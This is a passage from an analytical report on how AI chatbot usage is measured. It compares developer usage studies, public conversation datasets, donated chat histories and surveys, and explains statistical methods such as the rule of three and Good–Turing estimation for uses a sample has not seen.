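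Handa and colleagues matched each of a million conversations to a single task. No model can carefully weigh 20,000 tasks at once, so they first used Clio to arrange the tasks in a tree. A model then chose a broad branch for each conversation, then a narrower one, until it reached a task. Each task belongs to an occupation, and each occupation to one of about two dozen groups. A request to fix a web page, for example, might be matched to a web developer's task, which falls in the computer and mathematical group. That group accounted for 37.2% of conversations, followed by arts, design and media with 10.3%.

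The other companies use the list differently. Google first clusters similar conversations and then matches each cluster to a task. Microsoft classifies conversations only down to the 332 intermediate activities. It records every activity it detects, separately for what the user wants and for what Copilot does. Conversations averaged 1.7 activities on the user's side and 3.3 on Copilot's. If a user's request involves two activities, each counts as half.

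O*NET lets researchers compare AI use with official statistics on employment and pay. Handa and colleagues found that Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in about 4%. Google's figures were around 30% and 3%. The two sets of figures are similar but not directly comparable, because Google counted a task only if it had at least 25 users, while Handa and colleagues required five accounts and 15 conversations. A task that barely meets the threshold counts as much as one with a hundred thousand conversations, so the percentages don't measure how much of an occupation's work people do with AI.

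In March, Anthropic reported that 49% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in its usage data. This figure is even harder to compare because it combines all the editions so far. A task that appeared in one edition stays in the count, so the figure can rise even if use of Claude narrows.

### What the list of jobs leaves out

Handa and colleagues point out that many conversations matched to dietitians' tasks probably come from people thinking about their own meals, not from dietitians. Conversely, in Anthropic's later survey, managers made up 23% of the respondents, but tasks from management occupations made up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers also write emails and look things up. Microsoft can identify users' occupations more reliably because it knows their job titles and employers.

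The match also treats personal questions as paid work and so assigns them an hourly wage. Anthropic estimates the value of a task from the wages of the Americans who do it, and by this measure the average value of tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November 2025 and February 2026. The main reason was an increase in simple questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, along with a decline in coding.

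Tasks in O*NET often combine several activities. For example, one task for food science technicians is to calculate moisture, salt content or ingredient percentages with mathematical and chemical procedures. A home baker's question about how much salt to add to a larger batch of dough matches only part of that task. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where can AI be used?* that it is often difficult to tell which part of such a task applies, and they split O*NET's tasks into about 16,000 simpler activities. Using these activities would give finer categories, but they would still describe only what somebody does.

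O*NET doesn't record the people affected by the work it describes. Microsoft's list of activities in Copilot Chat includes "Perform recruiting or hiring activities" and "Evaluate patient condition or treatment options". Both passed the team's minimum of 0.05% of activity, though they round to zero per cent. The recruiting label could cover both an employee who wants a friendlier job advert and one who pastes in 40 applications and asks which to reject. The AI Act lists filtering applications as high-risk, but not polishing an advert. The label doesn't record whether there were any applicants, what the employer decided about them, or whether anybody followed Copilot's suggestion.

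Researchers have tried to measure what conversations achieve. Anthropic has Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded, and Microsoft rates whether Copilot completed the activity, using a method that earlier research checked against human raters and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a user may still discard a summary that was complete and well liked. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how people use Claude's answers, and Iscenko and colleagues say much the same about Gemini.

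Asking users directly could fill some of the gap. For its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. The survey mainly covered their jobs and expectations, but a developer could use the same approach to ask whether somebody else's application or benefits depended on the model's answer. Studying rare uses would require a much larger sample, and some people would not want to admit to them.

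### How fast the figures change

In Anthropic's studies, computer and mathematical tasks fell only slightly in 13 months, from 37.2% to 35% of Claude.ai conversations, and a newer set of occupational codes may explain some or all of that change. Other shares changed faster. In the three months to February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations, coursework fell from 19% to 12%, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

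Anthropic thinks this change partly reflects AI spreading from students and programmers to other people, but the February sample also fell during university holidays in some countries. Coursework's share of use fell by 12 percentage points where most students were on a break and by five where they weren't. The sampled week also coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many people who had never used Claude. Asking for sports scores was among the uses most typical of newer customers.

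A one-week sample can also be unrepresentative because usage varies with the day and the time of year. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, and the share of personal use in chat and Cowork rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, requests for help with tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a study of that week alone would overstate how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

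In Microsoft's daily data for 114 days of 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of Copilot prompts, while requests to improve a text rose from less than 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues suggest that people are using Copilot less as a search engine and more as a collaborator, but they caution that the period was short. These figures are shares of prompts, so people may have looked up just as much as before while editing a lot more.

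The change has been faster in products where AI agents do the work. OpenAI found that in January 2026, the heaviest-using tenth of its business customers generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as firms near the middle. By June, they generated 8.3 times as many. According to The Next Web, the number of active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of the year, and requests for tasks that would take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold.

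### When one request becomes hundreds of actions

Anthropic says it had to change its methods for the June report because chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude. Exchanges in a chat are easy to count, but an agent may work for hours on one instruction, reading files, running programs and checking its own results.

The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A study that counts users' messages would therefore record about 13 times as much blog writing in chat and Cowork as in Claude Code for the same number of posts. If many bloggers switched to agents, blogging would appear to fall sharply even if they wrote as many posts as before.

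API figures have the opposite problem, because Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls and Anthropic's pipeline labels them as distinct tasks. One programmer's afternoon could be counted many times over, as testing, documentation, database work and a dozen other things. Anthropic says API use stayed about as concentrated as before in early 2026, even though coding was growing, because the extra coding was spread over so many categories that none of them grew much.

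Counting whole sessions avoids both problems. Anthropic's study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. But a session can last a minute or a working day, and the study included only interactive sessions, in which a person takes part. It therefore left out agents that companies run on a schedule with nobody watching, where an unnoticed mistake may matter most.

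The mix of uses can differ between products, even among people doing similar work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but 48.1% of Claude Code sessions.

Agents also make the categories less informative, because they write code to get other things done. In OpenAI's sample of more than 10 million business messages, coding made up almost 60% of the messages that designers sent to agents. A designer whose agent programs an interactive mock-up is presumably still doing design work. Recruiters devoted 32% of their messages to what OpenAI calls system and agent operations, which could mean copying interview dates into a calendar or moving rejected candidates out of a database.

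## Independent checks on developers' usage studies

Outsiders cannot reclassify the private conversations behind these figures, but Anthropic has let some academics choose the questions. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), it ran Clio on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations to answer an academic team's questions, including how critical each task was and how politely users wrote. The team still depended on Anthropic's sample and software, so a fully independent check needs evidence from elsewhere, such as public collections of conversations, chat histories that users share, surveys or social media posts.

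### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory, a public platform led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre of MIT, combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to have collected. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the platform contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025. Reuel told Guo that there is no independent source to corroborate the companies' reports.

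Longpre, Reuel and colleagues found that Anthropic's filter to select work-related conversations would remove about 48% of the Observatory's collection. Someone who assumes a filtered study covers all use could therefore greatly overestimate the share of work-related uses. For example, if a filter removes 48% of conversations and programming makes up 37% of the rest, programming is only about 19% of the total.

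Anthropic can fairly answer that the filter suits the study's purpose. Handa and colleagues set out to measure the use of AI across tasks in the economy, and a request for a bedtime story doesn't belong in that measurement. Anthropic's later reports also give the share of personal use. The 48% is therefore more a reason to be careful when quoting the Economic Index than a fault in it.

The Observatory's team also found differences in use between companies' models, and even between models from the same company, that company reports tend not to capture. This is plausible, since the work shares of Gemini and Copilot differ widely. But the 24,521 conversations cover 52 models, an average of about 470 per model. For a use that makes up 10% of a model's conversations, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. If most of one model's conversations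 came from a single collection, an apparent difference between models could also reflect a difference between collections.

Developers have far larger samples. Google's study covered about 600 times as many interactions as the Observatory has conversations. A use found in one in a thousand conversations would appear about 25 times in the Observatory and more than 14,000 times in Google's sample. A larger sample reduces random error, but it still leaves out people who use a competitor's product instead.

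### Who is in the public datasets

Most independent work on AI use relies on a few public datasets, each with users recruited in an unusual way. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) compared seven of them, counting two releases of WildChat separately.

| Dataset | Where the conversations come from |
|---|---|
| WildChat (two releases) | People who got free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in return for letting researchers publish their chats |
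| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors in 2023 to a demonstration chatbot and to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models |
| Arena 140K | People who compared two models and voted on the answers in 2025 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who chose to share a conversation |
| ShareChat | Users of five chatbots who made a conversation public |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, some of whom had instructions to provoke harmful answers |

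The French government has added another such source. Its comparison site, which *compar:IA* (2026) describes, publishes French-language conversations under an open licence.

Suh and Chang sorted three of the datasets with the Observatory's taxonomy, which allows a conversation to belong to several categories. Technology came up in 45% of WildChat conversations and 66% of ShareGPT's. Adult and illicit content came up in 10.4% of LMSYS conversations but 1.8% of ShareGPT's, perhaps because few people share such chats. Estimates of how often people ask for this material could therefore differ nearly sixfold, depending on the dataset.

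Conversations also vary in length. The median is eight turns in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset that records users' thoughts alongside their messages, and two in WildChat and LMSYS.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's private logs of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. By about September 2024, simple factual questions made up 49% of Copilot conversations but 17% of WildChat's, while requests to generate text made up 12% of Copilot's and 55% of WildChat's. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards because WildChat's later data contained so many identically worded prompts, apparently from automated processes.

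Bing Copilot isn't typical either, since people who open a search engine tend to have a factual question. But WildChat's slant adds to the doubts about OpenAI's classifiers, because the company checked them on WildChat conversations.

### What category shares leave out

Suh and Chang tested how different the seven datasets are by training a program to guess which dataset a conversation came from. They took 50,000 English conversations from each, deleted telltale markers such as the placeholders that replace names, and hid the chatbot's replies. They used an existing language model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on 40,000 conversations per dataset to predict the source from those numbers.

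The classifier named the right dataset for 53% of the conversations it hadn't seen, compared with 14% for guessing. It did best on the paid workers' conversations, correctly identifying 86% of them, and worst on the larger WildChat release, which it often confused with the smaller one. In a test with three datasets, it was 69% accurate using only the user's opening message, compared with 73% using all the user's messages. The number and length of the messages barely helped.

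They then tested whether differences in category shares could explain this result. For each pair among WildChat, LMSYS and ShareGPT, they selected equal numbers of conversations from both datasets, with the same average length and the same shares of each topic, request type and follow-up type. The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 79–86% to 75–83%, where guessing gives 50%.

In the reverse test, by contrast, most of the difference in category shares disappeared when Suh and Chang selected conversations that the classifier scored alike. For LMSYS and ShareGPT, the gap in types of request fell from 13 percentage points to 1.6, barely more than the 1.3 they got by splitting one dataset at random.

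Two groups of users can have identical category shares and still write recognisably different messages. Suppose 30% of conversations in each of two collections ask for advice, but students in one want help choosing a course and landlords in the other want help evicting a tenant. A report that gives only the 30% would make the two collections look the same. Matching shares are therefore weak evidence that a developer's sample and an independent one contain the same uses, although very different shares do show that something differs.

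The experiment doesn't show that the hidden differences matter for governance. The classifier may rely partly on phrasing habits or on the topics people were discussing in 2023, and Suh and Chang did not isolate the causes. The experiment also can't show which dataset, if any, is representative.

### Donated histories

Data donation avoids some of the problems with public datasets. Participants give researchers past conversations that they had for their own reasons, on a product they had chosen. The researchers know roughly who each participant is and can often read the text.

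Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dated from December 2022 to February 2026. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site where people do small paid jobs. Participants downloaded their complete history from OpenAI, and a program on their own computer removed names and contact details before they uploaded it.

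Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and work and coursework each made up about a fifth of the total. Work made up 18.5% of conversations in India, compared with the 27% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues reported for ChatGPT worldwide. A plausible reason is that many participants are students and fewer have office jobs than in the general population.

The pair then sorted the conversations twice, once with OpenAI's 24 categories and once by letting an algorithm find clusters separately in each country. OpenAI's categories gave a familiar picture, with "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing" making up 72% of conversations. The clusters showed more of what was particular to each country:

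- Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2%.
- Health and wellness was the largest in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%).
- Current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, at 7.0%.
- Earning money online was among the top five in India and Pakistan.
- Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil.
- Religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

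OpenAI's list has categories for translation and health, so it would capture some of these uses. But it doesn't record which languages people translate between, and a question about religious practice can be put under "Practical Guidance" alongside one about symptoms. The online-earning clusters may also partly result from recruiting on a site where people earn money online.

To check the labels, one of the pair sorted 194 conversations by hand without seeing the classifiers' answers. The classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. The one that separates asking, doing and expressing agreed 81% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for lucky agreement:

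κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.82 for the purpose classifier but only 0.55 for the intent classifier. Solving for *p*ₑ gives a chance agreement of about 33% on purpose and about 58% on intent, where one or two labels cover most conversations.

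The classifier was weakest on "expressing" (sharing feelings or reflections). The human labeller agreed with only 35% of the conversations the classifier put in this category, while the classifier caught 78% of those the human put there. By the end of the period, the classifier was placing about a fifth of conversations in the category. If the same error rates hold throughout, the true share is nearer 9% (20% × 0.35 ÷ 0.78). United Nations University reports a similar figure from OpenAI's study, which put 11% of messages under "expressing", although the two studies use different definitions and units.

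Nobody checked the labels for the 24 topics against human judgement. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella only compared the resulting shares with OpenAI's published ones, which is a weak test given Suh and Chang's results. They also used an OpenAI model to apply OpenAI's categories, so an error built into the categories and the model would appear in both studies.

One of the pair also read 400 of the "expressing" conversations in full. Nearly all included a practical request, and the personal details often changed what the request was about. A user in Brazil pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that made it hard to fulfil. The conversation would probably be labelled religion or health, and neither label would convey what the user needed. Reading conversations in full comes closer to identifying a use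 case than anything the developers have published, but one person read only 400 of more than 200,000 conversations.

The text of the conversations is not public, because years of personal history can identify someone even without a name. The pair released the label for each conversation, and academics can apply to see part of the text.

In another donation study, *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam and colleagues (2026) found that donors increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion, and that conversations in which they followed a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the period. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses chat histories from 2,626 paid American volunteers and covers both ChatGPT and Gemini.

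People who donate their chats choose to take part, and that choice can distort the results. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered people an entertaining report on their own chats in return for their data. They recruited 82 Americans through social media, most of them under 35. Participants worried that others would judge them, even though the system removed identifying details and let them delete anything before donating. The conversations people are most reluctant to donate probably differ systematically from the rest.

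Fang and colleagues report that 73% of participants showed signs of relying too much on AI to manage their emotional and professional lives. But their system, as instructed, produced three "red flags" for every participant, whether or not there was anything to worry about, so the figure probably reflects that instruction more than the participants' behavior.

### Asking people

Surveys can reach users of any AI product as well as people who use none. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of American workers what they use generative AI for in their jobs. They found use in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half the workers used it. The share of workers who use AI can't be calculated from chat logs, because the logs don't include workers who never use a chatbot.

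Bick and colleagues also argue that studies of chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. When a nurse asks a chatbot to tidy a note about a patient, the log may show only that somebody edited a text. David Deming, one of the team, also worked on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, so this criticism comes partly from someone familiar with the logs.

People can also report what happened after the conversation. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which some people said they used chatbots to diagnose themselves and others to understand what a doctor had told them. Nearly all found the information helpful, though that doesn't mean it was correct. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an American freelancer credits Claude with helping to reach a correct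 diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. The log would show a question about symptoms, but not whether the diagnosis proved correct. However, Anthropic interviewed only users who accepted an invitation, and someone with a story like that has more reason to accept than someone who uses Claude for routine tasks such as converting recipes.

Other survey answers concern feelings that users may never mention in their chats. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report on an Elon University survey in which 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 39% said they sometimes felt they were cheating. Users who feel this way may also underreport how much they use chatbots.

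Figures on adoption vary widely between surveys. In the Elon survey, 65% of American adults said in May 2026 that they had used a language model in the past week. Pew had found in February that only 49% had *ever* used a chatbot, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a copy of an ABC News story. Pew also found that 24% used one daily. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that in polling by Epoch AI, a research institute, and Ipsos, only 8% of adults used AI on at least six days a week in March, and 19% did by August. Because use was growing quickly, differences in wording and choice of respondents must account for much of the gap between Pew's 24% and the 8% a month later.

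Memory is another source of error. Epoch AI's draft questionnaire, *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, asks people how many messages they sent to chatbots in the past seven days. Few people could answer that accurately, though a developer could count the messages exactly from its server records. Brown (2026), in *How Are People Using AI Daily?*, argues that people asked to recall their use describe the impressive successes and failures and leave out the mundane. Her argument is reasonable, although it benefits her employer, dscout, which sells studies in which people answer questions while they are using a product.

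### When therapy comes first

*How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (Zao-Sanders, 2026), published in the Harvard Business Review in June 2026, is the latest of Zao-Sanders's rankings of AI uses based on public posts. According to Neodata Group's article of the same name, it draws on nearly 13,000 examples from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, and therapy and emotional support come first. When OpenAI published its study of ChatGPT in 2025, Belshaw pointed out in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* how much it differed from Zao-Sanders's earlier ranking, which relied mainly on Reddit and did not explain its method.

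A much larger donated collection provides a test of the ranking. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, about 3.4 million in all. Unlike the Observatory's collection, this is larger than some developers' samples. A classifier labeled 22% of the conversations as concerning health, broadly defined to include emotional support. Emotional support made up 20% of those, or about 4% of all conversations.

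That 4% could be too low, since people who talk to a chatbot about their marriage may be less willing to join a panel that shares their chats. But self-selection has a stronger effect on public posts, because people decide whether each use is worth telling strangers about. Suppose emotional support makes up 4% of conversations and help with writing makes up 20%. If one in 100 emotional support conversations leads to a post, but only one in 1,000 writing conversations does, then 100,000 conversations produce 40 posts about emotional support and 20 about writing, which makes emotional support look twice as common as help with writing.

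The ranking also depends on how finely it divides the uses. If it splits writing into emails, cover letters, speeches and product descriptions, a single entry for therapy can rank above each of them while being much smaller than all of them together. Therapy could then come first without accounting for a large share of use.

One advantage of public posts over the logs is that the writer often explains what the conversation meant to them. Someone who writes that a chatbot got them through a divorce reveals a purpose and a result that a category such as "advice" omits. The posts can therefore show that a use exists and why people value it, but they are an unreliable measure of how common it is.

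### Where the evidence agrees

Independent evidence supports one of the developers' main findings, that most consumer chatbot use is unrelated to work. In the four-country study, work made up about a fifth of conversations. That is lower than OpenAI's mid-2025 figure but consistent with the study's younger users.

Health is the other subject that researchers keep finding, whichever method they use. The table shows how much the figure depends on what they count. The 29% comes from KFF, a health policy organisation whose poll the ABC News story also covers.

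| Evidence | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers panel | Conversations mainly about health | 10.2% |
| Rutgers panel | Conversations about health in any way, including emotional support | 22% |
| Rutgers panel | People with at least one conversation that had health as a main or secondary subject | 49% |
| Donated histories, India | Conversations in clusters about health | 10.1% |
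| Donated histories, Brazil | Conversations in clusters about health | 17.3% |
| KFF survey | American adults who use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew survey | American chatbot users who use chatbots for medical advice | 20% |

The conversation shares from the Rutgers panel and from India are almost identical, although the researchers studied different people with different methods. In the Rutgers panel, 49% of people had a conversation about health, while 20% of the chatbot users in Pew's survey said they sought medical advice. The panel's definition is broader, and some people may not think of a question about a sore knee as medical advice.

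This agreement on health is more convincing than the agreement on OpenAI's broad categories because the methods have less in common. Rutgers used its own list of 28 subjects, the four-country figures come from open clusters, and the surveys don't use conversations. Results for programming and emotional support vary so much with the product and how researchers recruit people that no single share deserves much confidence.

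The logs, data donations, surveys and posts all cover people who knew they were using a chatbot, so they leave out people who use a model without knowing it, such as patients whose messages pass through a clinic's scheduling software.

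## What a sample says about uses it has not seen

A use missing from a usage study may not exist, or the sample may have missed it. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. United Nations University puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly for surgery, biology and codebreaking. Their methods can put an upper limit on how common a particular missing use is, and can estimate how much use falls into all the missing categories together.

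### The rule of three

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. It explains a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular complication, a doctor can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*.

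To see why, call the true rate *p*. The chance that *n* patients in a row avoid the complication is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The rule finds the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a series of *n* patients would include at least one case more than 95% of the time. Even for 20 patients, the approximation gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

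In the surgical series that Eypasch and colleagues examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Under this rule, the upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations.

The rule also works for messages if the sample is random. If none of 1.1 million messages shows a particular use, its share is below 3 in 1.1 million, or about 0.00027%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that could still be roughly 6,800 messages daily. (Using all 1.58 million messages would lower the limit to about 4,700, but messages from one conversation are often about the same thing, so the number of conversations is the safer choice for *n*.) The limit is higher for OpenAI's regular Signals series, which samples 100,000 messages for each month. A use that never appears in one month's sample could still account for 75,000 messages a day.

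The limit is inversely proportional to the sample size. To bring it down to ten messages a day, OpenAI would have to classify about 750 million messages and find no instance of the use. Even a classifier that wrongly reported the use once in every 100,000 messages would raise 7,500 false alarms, and somebody would have to read them to confirm that the true count was zero.

Published results also leave out much more than the samples do. Anthropic reported a type of request in 2025 only if it appeared in at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a type of request could make up nearly one in 2,000 and go unreported. OpenAI rounds the shares in Signals to the nearest 0.1%, so any category below 0.05% appears as zero. At 2.5 billion messages a day, such a category could include up to 1.25 million messages a day.

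The 6,800 is a ceiling, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such ceilings can mislead when used in further calculations. For example, a regulator might list 1,000 worrying uses and find none of them in the sample. Adding up 1,000 ceilings would give 6.8 million messages a day, but if every use were at its ceiling, the sample would contain about 3,000 examples. Since it contains none, the rule applies to the whole group, and the 1,000 uses together account for at most 6,800 messages a day. The regulator may also know things that the rule ignores, such as how few hospitals have bought a licence, and the paper recommends using all such information rather than relying on a cautious limit.

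### Estimating the share of unseen uses

The rule of three works only for uses that somebody has thought to look for. Other uses need a different method, which Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credits largely to Alan Turing. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it grew out of Good and Turing's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. In Good's description, if a sample of *N* animals includes *n*₁ species that appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about *n*₁/*N*.

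Here is an invented sample of 100 conversations:

| Use | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Fixing code | 30 |
| Writing emails | 25 |
| Homework | 20 |
| Recipes | 15 |
| Travel plans | 4 |
| Complaints to a landlord | 2 |
| Naming a pet | 1 |
| Reading a knitting pattern | 1 |
| Translating a gravestone | 1 |
| Sorting job applicants | 1 |

Four uses appear only once in the 100 conversations, so the estimated chance that the next conversation has a use not in the table is 4/100, or 4%. Single appearances matter because those four conversations are the only ones whose use does not appear among the other 99, so any of them would have introduced a new use if it had come last. The estimate assumes that the next conversation is as likely to introduce a new use as a conversation picked at random from the 100 is to be one of those four.

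Good's general formula gives the combined share of all categories seen exactly *r* times as about (*r* + 1)*n*ᵣ₊₁/*N*, where *n*ᵣ₊₁ is the number of categories seen *r* + 1 times. For *r* = 0, this is the estimate above. For *r* = 1, it gives 2 × 1/100, so the four uses seen once probably make up about 2% of all conversations, compared with 4% of the sample. Rare uses that turn up in a small sample are usually overrepresented in it. Good recommends smoothing the counts first, and with numbers this small the estimate is very rough.

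*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to facts in a model's training data, restates a proven limit on the method's error. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln 80/*N*) of the true share. For the 100 conversations, this limit is 52 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful, though the usual error is much smaller than this worst case. For 1.1 million conversations, it is about half a percentage point. Even if a study that large found no category with exactly one member, the limit would still allow for about 12 million messages a day in categories it had missed. *Besting Good–Turing* proposes a more accurate estimator, but any such method starts from the same counts.

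A small unseen share can also include a very large number of categories. Efron and Thisted (1976) studied Shakespeare's known works, which contain about 885,000 words. Of these, 31,534 are different and 14,376 appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is 1.6%. Yet Efron and Thisted calculated that he knew at least 35,000 more words, and they state that no upper limit can be estimated. For the same reason, a developer could show that its list of uses covers most conversations but could not show that the list is complete.

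Outsiders can't make this estimate from the companies' published figures, because the minimum group sizes that protect privacy remove the categories seen only once, which the estimate depends on. A developer could calculate it internally and publish the result without describing anyone's conversation.

### How long the tail is

Many of the things people ask for are individually rare, and statisticians call these the long tail. Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks in its November 2025 sample of Claude.ai conversations. The most common, fixing errors in software, made up only 6%. By February 2026, the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% of conversations, and the other four fifths or so were spread over thousands of tasks. Use through Anthropic's API is more concentrated, with the top ten tasks making up 33%, up from 28% the previous August (Anthropic, 2026).

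According to Anthropic, the least-used 80% of task categories accounted for only 12.7% of Claude.ai conversations and 10.5% of API traffic in August 2025. If there were about 3,000 categories then too, the least-used 2,400 averaged about 53 conversations each in a sample of a million. Anthropic also found that the shares roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item is about a tenth as common as the first. But it fitted that pattern only to tasks with at least 0.1% of use, so the pattern can't be assumed to hold for rarer ones.

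New tasks have also become rare. Almost every task in the February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier one. This is close to a direct test of what Good–Turing is meant to predict, and it suggests that few of the job tasks people bring to Claude.ai in any number remain unseen. However, O*NET is a fixed list, so uses that its compilers never imagined may have been classified under existing tasks.

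### Finer categories, disguised requests and new products

The estimated unseen share depends on how finely the researchers divide uses into categories. If all 100 conversations in the invented sample went under "producing text", no category would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 0%. If each conversation had its own full description, every category would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%. Estimates from real studies fall between these extremes.

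Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, demonstrated this with recordings from wearable motion sensors. They measured the share of recordings that fell into categories with too few examples. That share rose as they divided the same recordings more finely, from 14 categories based on activity, to 44 when they added the sensor's tilt, to 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. In a separate test on 275 hospital admissions, about 95% fell into categories with fewer than five examples, partly because the sample was so small. Pal and colleagues point out that merging categories can only make coverage look better.

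The estimate can also be too high. According to *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a program that fails to merge two phrasings of the same thing counts too many items as seen once, which raises the estimate. Clio could make this mistake because it sometimes splits one topic in two.

Disguised uses are a different problem, because a classifier may not recognise them even when they are in the sample. A fraudster who wants a fake message from a bank can ask for a polite reminder to customers to confirm their details, and a classifier will probably count that as business writing. If a classifier recognises only a fraction *s* of the cases, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 3/(*ns*) instead of 3/*n*. If it recognises one case in ten, the ceiling of 6,800 messages a day rises to 68,000. Nobody can measure *s* for uses that people successfully conceal.

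Some studies also remove suspicious traffic. Anthropic's August 2025 sample included only conversations that its systems had not flagged as potential safety violations, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) leaves out banned users. This makes sense for studying ordinary use, but if a harmful use is missing from the sample, that is almost no evidence that it doesn't occur. The filters don't catch everything, either. Anthropic found that a notable fraction of the activity in Utah might have come from coordinated abuse.

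Both formulas also assume that the next conversation comes from the same population as the sample. But some uses may not exist until somebody tries them, and the mix of existing uses can change quickly. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, the shares of API traffic devoted to automated sales outreach and to monitoring markets and proposing investments each at least doubled in three months.

People also change what they do as they get used to a product. OpenAI sorted messages into 53 categories and found that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many of them as in their first month. A sample taken while a product is growing fast will include many new users and may understate how varied its uses will become. Anthropic expects that classifying Claude's work "will remain a moving target".

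### Rare uses that matter

A use that makes up a small share of traffic can still affect many people. The 6,800 messages a day that the ChatGPT sample could miss add up to about 2.5 million a year. If each one asked which of several emergency patients a doctor should see first, the use would affect millions of patients. Requests for recipes are far more common, but a mistake in a recipe usually does much less harm.

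Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each thinly covered category by a weight for how serious the consequences are. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about knitting patterns, with a weight of 1, and one in a million is about choosing between emergency patients, with a weight of 10,000. Choosing between patients then counts ten times as much as knitting. The weights are hard to choose because every category needs one, including those that have never appeared, and somebody has to imagine a use before they can decide how much it matters.

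Even one conversation may be too many for the most extreme kinds of misuse. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, or over 900 billion a year. If only one of a year's messages gave somebody the missing step in making a weapon, a random sample of 1.1 million messages would have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of including it.

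## Uses that reach a model through an API or another company's product

Estimates of unseen use start from a sample, but the developer has no conversations to sample for much business traffic. When a company builds a model into its software, the developer may keep the text of the software's requests for only a few weeks, or may never receive it. Even the complete text often doesn't show what the model is being used for.

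### What the developer holds

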